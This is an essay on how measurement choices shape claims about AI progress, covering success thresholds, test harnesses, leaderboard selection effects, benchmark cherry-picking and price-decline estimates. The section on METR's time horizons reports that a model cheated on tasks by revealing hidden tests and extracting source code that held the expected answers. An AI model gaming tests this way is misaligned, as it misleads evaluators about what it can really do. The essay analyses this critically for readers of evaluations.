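In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the 50% success threshold arbitrary and argues that a chart based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. This is a good objection to assuming that a model with a 16-hour horizon can be trusted with 16-hour jobs, and METR agrees that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. It is a weaker objection to the growth rate, since Marcus describes the 80% chart as having the same general shape at a much lower level.

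A 99% horizon would address Marcus's point more directly, but METR can't measure one. METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of errors. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Best of several attempts and success every time

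Someone reporting a score can also change the bar by giving the model several attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance of succeeding every time is

p^k

Benchmark reports often call these pass@k and pass^k. For a model with p = 0.6, they are already far apart at two attempts.

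| Attempts | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 5 | 99% | 8% |

The model could therefore appear in one headline as nearly perfect and in another as failing more than nine times in ten. The more useful figure depends on the job. The middle column matters to a programmer whose tests can reliably pick out the working attempt, while the last column matters more to an airline that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision.

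The two measures also show progress at different times. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of at least one success in five attempts rises from 67% to 92%, while the chance of five successes rises only from about 0% to 1%. If p then rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the first measure rises only from 99% to almost 100%, while the second rises from 8% to 33%. A company could show rapid progress throughout by reporting the first measure in the early years and the second later, and a sceptic could show almost none by doing the reverse.

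For example, Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra launched with a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled software. If the attempts were independent and every task was equally hard, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 70%, since 1 − (1 − 0.70)^4 ≈ 0.992. If some tasks were harder than others, the average single-attempt rate would be higher, up to 99.2% if the model solved the same tasks every time. OpenAI's figure is clearly labelled, but a model that fails 30% of the time at the first attempt could achieve it.

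Agents with the same average score on a benchmark can differ in how reliably they solve each task. One agent with a score of 60% might always solve the same 60% of tasks, while another might have a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. After five attempts at every task, the first agent has still solved 60% of tasks, and has solved them every time. The second has solved about 99% of tasks at least once but only about 8% all five times. Telling the two agents apart requires running each task more than once.

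### Accuracy and consistency over 24 months

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the benchmarks GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They ran each task five times, and also tried reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats.

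Their measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)^2

where p is now the share of the five runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and it is lowest when successes and failures are evenly split. (With only five runs, an agent that succeeded purely at random half the time would still average about 0.2.)

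Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but this consistency measure stayed low for all the models. The smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents judge their own chances of success, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

This is good evidence that accuracy alone overstates how dependable agents have become. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because most models already score close to the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed formats, so those parts of the overall score have little room to rise. The standard error of an accuracy score on τ-bench can also be about 10 percentage points with 26 tasks.

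Consistency can fall while an agent improves. If its success rate p on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency, measured as (2p − 1)^2, falls from 0.64 to 0, because at 10% the agent failed reliably. Rabanser and colleagues saw a milder form of this on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they nearly always failed them. The share of tasks that an agent completes on all five runs avoids this problem because it can only rise as p rises.

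Reliability improved noticeably in some respects. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better and break fewer rules, such as those about checking a customer's identity. A claim based only on consistency scores would leave out these gains, although one based only on accuracy scores would exaggerate the progress in reliability.

*What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by the business software company causaLens, reports that accuracy on the GAIA benchmark rises by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, a sevenfold gap. Those rates come from a preprint by Rabanser and colleagues that covered 14 models. They have corrected a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier version, so the ratio may no longer hold. They also used only one agent setup per benchmark and note that another could give quite different results.

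### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much the test setup matters. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scores models partly on how few moves they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower-scoring one, so a bigger budget can't explain the improvement. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the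 Standard harness.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between providers. It is also the right harness for comparing Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's published score of 7.8% came from it. Many reports nevertheless compared that score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

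OpenAI had already tested Sol with settings similar to the Provider Adapter's, so a reader can compare the two models in both ways.

| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points |
| OpenAI's preferred settings for both | 38.3% | 99.9% | 62 points |
| Standard for Sol, Provider Adapter for Astra | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 points |

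The middle row is approximate because Sol's 38.3% is from the public games, while Astra's score is from a partly private set. The public games seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them in the standard setup, so the gain would probably have been larger if both had played the same games. Astra improved a great deal in either setup, but about 30 to 40 points of the gain in the mixed comparison come from the change of harness.

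OpenAI has a reasonable case for its settings. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, do neither, so a score with both settings on better reflects the performance customers get.

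The Standard harness is better for tracking progress under fixed conditions, while the Provider Adapter is better for estimating what a product can do. ARC Prize now reports labeled scores from both. A chart of Provider Adapter scores alone would soon look like a plateau, because a model that scores 99.9% has almost no room to improve.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was also uncertain, but the uncertainty came from scoring. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. For instance, Sol found ways to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

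| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

From Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 to METR's report on Sol in late June 2026, the doubling time would be 197 days, 57 days or at most 38 days, depending on the row. Someone could use the top row to argue that progress had slowed to its long-run pace, or the bottom row to argue that it had sped up sharply.

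METR considers none of the three ways of scoring Sol's cheating attempts robust. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with tasks that it didn't do as intended. Counting it as failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

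The highest estimate is implausible because benchmark results that OpenAI shared with METR, together with the long-term trend, suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview.

Using one rule for every model doesn't fully remove bias from the trend. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so if newer models cheat more often, a growing share of their attempts fail and the measured trend flattens even if their underlying ability keeps rising. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a new prompt could change the size of this bias.

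### The browser test behind Claude Mythos Preview's 72%

A similar dispute arose over a security test that Anthropic published in April 2026. In *How scary is Claude Mythos*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said Claude Opus 4.6 could turn a bug it had identified in the Firefox browser into a serious attack only 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview could do it 72% of the time. Critics replied that this exaggerated the result.

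Both percentages come from the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic gave the models 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox and ran five trials from each group, 250 in all. The models worked on an imitation of one part of the browser, without several of the protections that surround that part in Firefox.

Anthropic disclosed these limits. It also reported that almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs.

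| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, all bugs | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Full or partial success, all bugs | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Full success, two bugs removed | – | 4.4% |
| Full or partial success, two bugs removed | 7.6% | 85.2% |

The measured effect of removing the two bugs also depends on the threshold for success. Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell by 94%, but the share of runs with at least partial success did not fall.

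Mythos Preview was clearly better at this task, and 72% against 1% is a fair comparison of the two models. Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available but could rarely use them. Anthropic counts four separate bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit fully and only one that Opus 4.6 could, unreliably.

Wiblin's wording also wrongly suggests that the models attacked the complete browser, using bugs they had found themselves. It makes 72% sound like the share of Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview can exploit. But the models could choose among the bugs in the set, so the 250 trials were closer to 250 attempts at one problem than to a sample of 250 bugs. Without the two easiest bugs, the headline figure would have been 4%.

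Wiblin was "50/50" on the charge that Mythos Preview's cyber abilities had been overstated (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). Mozilla has since provided evidence from the real browser. Its Firefox technology chief, Bobby Holley, quoted by Willison, said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had helped to identify. This supports the broader claim that the model is very capable in security work, but it doesn't confirm the 72%, because finding a flaw is a different task from exploiting one.

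Anthropic still used the Firefox test in a system card for newer models in September 2026. Information about the two fixed bugs may have entered those models' training data, which could raise their scores without any improvement in skill. A trend on this test would be more convincing if Anthropic kept reporting the version without the two bugs alongside the original.

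## Choosing among models and benchmarks

A trend depends on which models and tests an analyst chooses, even when every model takes the same test under the same conditions. Most charts of AI progress follow the frontier, the best model available at each date.

### Why records rise

The frontier is the highest score anyone has recorded so far. It never falls, so a lucky result remains the frontier until another model beats it.

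Testing more models raises the expected top score even if all the models are equally good. If every model had a 75% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points.

| Models tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75.0% |
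| 2 | 0.56 | 76.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 79.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 79.9% |

If people tested 10 such models in one year and 90 more in the next, the record would rise by about 2 points without any progress. Real models tend to get the same questions right or wrong, so chance affects the record less than in this example. An effect of this size hardly matters for a time horizon that has grown a hundredfold, but it matters a lot when a company claims a record by half a point.

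When models do differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, the share of that lead due to luck is on average

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of true ability)

If random errors in scores are half as large as the true differences between models, luck accounts for a fifth of the winner's lead over the average model. If the errors are as large as the true differences, luck accounts for half. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this overestimate the "winner's curse" and notes that the gaps between top models have narrowed, which makes luck's share larger. Models set a new top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, 13 times in 2025. Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove the bias, because it comes from random error rather than from models having seen the answers.

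*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) describes the extreme case, a classifier that only guesses. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of 100 such classifiers would typically get about 62 right, and anyone who saw only that one might think it had some skill.

An overestimate of constant size raises a whole trend line without changing its slope. But if the number of entries grows over time, the overestimate grows too, and the slope becomes too steep. One model can now account for several entries. In October 2026, for example, the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, listed Claude Opus 5.5 separately at "high" and "max" effort. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which measures the gaps between companies' advances on benchmarks, leaves three leaderboards out of its main analysis because variants and repeat submissions arrive far faster than flagship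 models.

### What a frontier trend leaves out

A frontier trend is appropriate for judging what the best available system can do. For example, someone worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether any accessible model can carry one out, so the average model's performance is irrelevant.

The best model's score is a poor guide to the performance people typically get, since many of them use cheaper or older models. Averaging all new releases wouldn't fix this because of another composition effect: a company that released five small models alongside one large one would pull the average down. Weighting each model's score by how much people use it would give a better estimate.

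In its January 2026 update, METR focused on the frontier and re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR skipped others because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the 14 models aren't a representative sample of what people were using, since 11 of them had set records.

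A frontier trend also depends on which strong models the testers evaluate. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had set records on METR's old task suite, at 109 and 173 minutes, but neither was among the 14. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. If one of them had been well ahead of the rest, the chart would have shown a pause in progress only because that model hadn't been tested.

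### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can benefit from the running maximum on purpose by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which on the usual chess-style scale gives

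chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million votes with a sample they collected from the site between January and March 2025. In that sample they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

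The scores of those variants are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, estimated the benefit by entering Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

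Arena replied that the first result was only noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a company can exploit noise by submitting several copies and keeping the best score. The 95% margins were about 21 points, so each score had a standard error of about 11. On average, the better of two identical copies would score 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

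Arena's estimate of the bias is smaller, around 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of 14 points. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6 points on the Arena scale. The best of 50 variants would score 2.25 times that above its true score. Four times as many votes would halve the overestimate.

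The much larger simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less reliable. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The first figure would require a standard deviation of 65 points between variants and the second only 27, so they can't both describe the same simulation. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. It also distinguishes picking a truly better variant, which it considers part of a benchmark's job, from picking a lucky one.

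A variant that truly wins more votes on Arena isn't necessarily a better model. Meta customised its "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick to appeal to human voters, and released a different version for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena team said Meta should have made this clearer. Collecting more votes would have made the customised model's score more precise, but wouldn't have shown how good the downloadable model was.

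Singh and colleagues also argue that companies with more models on the site collect more of its prompts and can train on them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can greatly raise scores on a similar test, but the gain on the live site could be much smaller.

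Arena has since changed some of its rules. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on it after release. The new votes reduce the part of the score due to luck. For example, if 3,000 earlier votes overestimated a score by 11 points and stayed in the average, 2,000 new votes would cut the overestimate to about 7 points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires companies that put a model on the site before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they plan to release.

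Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result permanently and capping the number of private variants, for instance at three at a time. Under a later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows multiple variants and shares their results only with the company, the practice Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. Willison had criticised Arena's first response for not addressing this practice, because the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well a company builds models. The leaderboard would show only one score whether a company's 27 variants all scored about the same or only one did well.

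### Different benchmarks, different headlines

The choice of benchmark can change how capable AI appears and how fast it appears to improve. METR applied its time-horizon method to other fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

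If a model's time horizon on software tasks were five hours, its horizon on visual computer use would be 3 to 7.5 minutes. Using METR's method, one writer could claim that AI can do half a day's work and another that it can't do ten minutes of work on a screen. If both horizons doubled every seven months, METR's original rate, computer use would be three to four years behind software. METR names poor perception as one cause of the gap, so better vision could close it sooner.

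Some collections of tasks may not have a meaningful time horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. A METR researcher considers price a decent stand-in for working hours and doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

Ordinary test scores also lead to very different headlines. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives scores on five popular mathematics and knowledge tests from when each test was released, along with the best scores by early 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores.

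| Benchmark | Year of release | Score at release | Later score | Score multiplied by | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2021 | 6.2% | 94.8% | 15 | 18 |
| GSM8K | 2021 | about 34% | 96.8% | 2.8 | 21 |
| SVAMP | 2021 | 43.8% | 93.7% | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| GPQA | 2023 | 38.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 48.9% | 92.3% | 1.9 | 6.6 |

A writer who wanted a dramatic figure could use MATH to say that AI had become 15 times better at mathematics. Someone using SVAMP, the middle benchmark by this measure, could say that scores had doubled. A sceptic could point out that the MMLU score hadn't even doubled in more than four years, although it started at 48.9% and so could never have risen to much more than double.

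Ranking benchmarks by the drop in errors instead of the rise in correct answers changes the order. GSM8K then shows the most progress and GPQA the least, but GPQA had been available for the shortest time, and its errors halved slightly faster per year than MMLU's. A median over several benchmarks is harder to manipulate than a single extreme result, but it still depends on who chose the benchmarks.

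### Making a method look best by choosing data sets

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much freedom the choice of data sets gives researchers who forecast time series, such as electricity use or shop sales. They ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets (the paper's table lists 14), then looked for small groups of data sets that made each method look best. There are 715 ways to pick 4 data sets out of 13.

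| Data sets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | – | 77% (10 of 13) |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 13 methods. With all the data sets included and no ties, only one method, or 8%, can rank first. The paper also says that going from three data sets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. It doesn't give the percentage of methods that can rank first with six data sets, but a fall from seven methods to four would be a 43% reduction, which is consistent with the claim.

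A paper can still mislead by reporting results on only six data sets. TCN, one of the 13 methods, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual data sets, yet a paper could present it as the best by choosing the right six. NHITS and ETS had the best typical rank, and ETS, a classical method, was the more consistent of the two.

These percentages describe what a determined cherry-picker could do, not how often researchers cherry-pick. Roque and colleagues say that studies typically use three to six data sets, sometimes just to save computing time. Four data sets chosen at random would mislead less often than the worst possible four, though they can still put the wrong model first.

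A useless method can look better than the standard one if researchers choose which data sets to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with an invented way of comparing time series that ignores the first quarter of each one. It beat the standard method on all twenty data sets chosen for the comparison, but the results on the full archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. The paper notes that an outsider normally can't tell whether someone chose a subset fairly or after seeing the results.

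### The benchmarks that AI developers report

AI companies also choose which results to put in a release announcement. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a mathematics test. Developers now favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-3. The Indian models in the study have their strongest results on the two older tests, where readers can't compare them directly with the leading models.

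Developers have a good reason to drop an old test, because steady gains in ability barely raise a score that is already near the top of its S-shaped curve. A company that kept reporting MMLU would seem to have stopped improving, while one that switched to a new test every year would keep reporting scores from the steep part of the curve. According to the study of Indian models, a developer might also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. A reader can't tell from the missing score alone which reason applied.

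*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collects the benchmarks in the headline tables of five release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and keeps only the ones that at least two reports cite. This excludes a benchmark that a single company picked because its model did well, though any benchmark that every company has dropped will still be missing.

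In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI looked for signs of selective reporting in benchmark scores. It split benchmarks into those for which a leading developer had published at least one result and those for which none had. It then estimated each model's ability separately from each group and compared the differences between the two estimates with those from random splits. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for particular benchmarks or reporting results strategically.

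This is some evidence against a large, general distortion. But one published score is enough to put a benchmark in the first group, so a few strategically chosen tests could go unnoticed among many ordinary ones. The analysis also can't show whether a company dropped a particular test after a bad result.

### Citing only what models still fail

A writer can hide progress by citing only tasks that models can't yet do. Such tasks are easy to find because people build benchmarks around them. A METR researcher says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly creates tasks that are beyond current models but may be within reach in one or two years. A low score on a new benchmark therefore partly reflects how its makers chose the tasks. It can also become outdated. The first score on MATH was 6.2%, and by 2025 models scored about 89 percentage points higher.

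If critics replace every solved task with a new unsolved one, the list of failures never gets shorter, however much the models improve. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) urges researchers to be careful when reporting the failures of language systems. A current failure still matters to someone who needs that task done, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving unless earlier models attempted the same task.

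Even tasks of similar length can support opposite claims about one model. On METR tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Enthusiasts and critics could each fill an article with examples that support their view.

Choosing tasks because a model failed them can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 40 tasks. It fails about 20 on its first run, and a critic turns those 20 into a new test, on which the model's recorded score is zero. The same model would complete about 10 of them on a second run, and so would a successor that is no better. The successor's maker could then truthfully report a rise from 0% to about 50%.

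## How a reader can check a trend claim

Readers usually can't rerun the tests behind a trend claim, but they can often check whether it holds beyond the figures chosen to support it. The checks below follow the choices discussed so far, and their order matters because comparing two growth rates makes sense only once the reader has established that they describe the same quantity.

1. Identify the exact quantity and its unit. A good definition would let someone else repeat the measurement. "AI gets ten times better every year" fails this check, because nobody could tell what to measure.
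2. Find out who or what the researchers measured and whether that group changed. Look for the number of users, tasks or models at both ends of the period, or for results from a fixed group. Be suspicious of a single total for a product whose user base doubled in the meantime.
3. Look up the growth at other percentiles. If the claim is about the longest or best cases, the source should also give the median and something in between, such as the 90th percentile. Phrases like "the longest sessions" are a poor substitute.
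4. Recalculate the rate from other start and end dates. Moving either date by a few months, or leaving out the first or last point, should change the rate only a little. If the period starts at a low point or ends at a record, there should be a reason for those dates that has nothing to do with the result.
5. Look for results at other success thresholds and in other test setups. The worst case is a trend in which the old and new models took the test under different conditions.
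6. Count the series that the claimant could have reported. If a company ran 20 benchmarks and published three, readers need to know how it picked them. "Selected benchmarks" isn't an explanation.
7. Find the uncertainty and what it covers. An interval may cover random error in the scores but not the choice of dates or curve. A precise rate fitted to four points, with no interval at all, deserves little trust.
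8. Check what later data showed. New results are a fair test of a rate published before them. It is a bad sign if people still quote the old rate in the present tense after newer estimates have replaced it.

### Three useful displays

A reader can use three charts to answer several of these questions at once. They can ask an author for the charts or draw rough versions from a published table.

A chart of growth by percentile plots the percentage change at each percentile. The line is level if every percentile grew by the same percentage. For the Claude Code run times, the line would stay near zero for nearly every percentile below the 99th and reach 80% at the 99.9th.

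A reader can check how much a trend depends on its start date by keeping the end date fixed and plotting the doubling time for every possible start. METR's January table provides three points for such a chart, and the doubling time falls by more than half from the earliest start to the latest. When the result varies that much, the choice of start date needs a justification. The variation alone doesn't prove that the pace really changed; proving that requires the break-date tests described earlier.

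A specification is one complete set of analysis decisions, and a specification curve shows how the result varies across many of them. Three start dates, two success thresholds, two test setups and two ways of fitting the line give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications, and a published claim usually reports one. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) proposes reporting every specification that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. The analyst plots all the results, then tests whether together they would be surprising if there were no effect.

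A specification curve usually has two panels, as Method Atlas' *Specification Curve* explains. The upper one shows the estimates from smallest to largest, and the lower one is a grid marking the choices behind each estimate. A reader can easily see in the grid whether all the steep rates have the same start date. Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on three published findings about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and about hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

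The analyst still decides which specifications are defensible, so a specification curve can be cherry-picked too. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) also warns against mixing specifications that aren't interchangeable, because many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. For example, 80% and 50% time horizons measure different things, so a reader shouldn't treat the gap between them as noise.

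### The source of a 200-fold price decline

The claim that the price of a given level of AI capability falls 200-fold a year is a good one to check, because the data behind it are public. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $5 next year and 2.5 cents the year after.

The figure comes from Epoch AI, which analysed prices up to February 2025. It took a score that an earlier model had reached, such as GPT-4's result on the GPQA Diamond science questions, and found the cheapest model that could match or beat that score at each date. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. Epoch AI repeated this for several scores on each of six benchmarks, which gave 21 series. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold.

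Anyone who says "200-fold a year" without giving a date is quoting the steeper of two medians, which is based on little more than a year of data.

The quantity measured is the list price per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes at length. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason. It also compared six of its trends with the cost of running the whole benchmark. In the case with the largest difference, the price per token fell 400-fold a year, while the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold a year.

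Each price series follows whichever model is cheapest at the time, so the model behind it changes. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond was GPT-4 itself in March 2023, at $37.50, and a small model called Phi 4 in December 2024, at $0.12. A customer who stayed with GPT-4 would not have benefited from that fall. The rate of decline also depends on which models are included. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a forum post, found much smaller and more uniform declines among models with open licences than among all models.

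### The effect of performance levels and dates

Epoch AI published the prices in each series, so a reader can break down the 200-fold figure. Performance levels serve the same role here as percentiles do in other claims. The table gives the median yearly price fall at each level, recalculated from Epoch AI's rounded prices, with the range in brackets. The last column covers the 19 series that have at least four prices after the cut.

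| Performance to match | All data | Since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 11-fold (9 to 18) | 12-fold (3 to 23) |
| The first GPT-4 | 42-fold (16 to 75) | 40-fold (25 to 760) |
| GPT-4 Turbo or a later model | 210-fold (36 to 860) | 700-fold (180 to 32,000) |
| All levels | 46-fold | 195-fold |

The bottom row reproduces Epoch AI's two medians, but few series are near the higher one, 200-fold a year. Since January 2024, only two of the 19 have fallen by between 50-fold and 250-fold a year. Companies that need only GPT-3.5's level of performance have seen a far slower decline than 200-fold, while those that need GPT-4 Turbo's level have usually seen a faster one.

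The later start date raises the median rate only for the highest levels, and that increase comes from a single price. GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 at its release in November 2023, and nothing cheaper matched it on these benchmarks until GPT-4o arrived at $7.50 the following May. Starting in January 2024 removes the $15 price, along with the six months in which the price of that level didn't change. The rate for matching GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond then rises from 46-fold to more than 900-fold a year.

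Epoch AI interprets the higher median as a sign that prices have recently been falling faster. That may be right, since prices did fall quickly in 2024. But leaving out a flat stretch just before a drop would make the drop look steeper even if the long-run pace had not changed.

### Verifying the ends of the range

The 9-fold figure is well supported because the line goes through six prices over 19 months. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from $2.00 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024.

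The 900-fold figure is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four prices over seven months. The price fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, a factor of about 62. The 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted line at the same slope to cover a full year.

The last of those four prices is for Phi 4, which scored 53%, exactly the score needed. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, two more expensive models from December 2024 and February 2025 would have taken its place, and the rate would have been about 150-fold.

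The choice of fitting method adds more uncertainty. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, another forum post, fitted the costs of reaching various scores on the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot in three ways. Ordinary least squares, which minimises errors in cost, gave a halving time of 2.43 months, equivalent to a fall of about 31-fold a year. The inverse version, which minimises errors in time, gave 1.03 months (about 3,200-fold a year), and a compromise between the two gave 1.41 months (about 360-fold). The three methods would agree if the points lay exactly on a line, so the spread mostly reflects how scattered the points are. The post acknowledges that the data cover a short period and lack many small, cheap models.

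The number of series overstates how much independent evidence there is. Epoch AI's 21 series draw on only 36 distinct prices, and Phi 4 is the last point in nine of the series. One unusually cheap model can therefore make the price decline steeper in many series at once.

### Slower declines in other studies

*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 MIT FutureTech study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. That range overlaps with only the very bottom of Epoch AI's range, although both studies hold benchmark performance constant and use Epoch AI's benchmark data.

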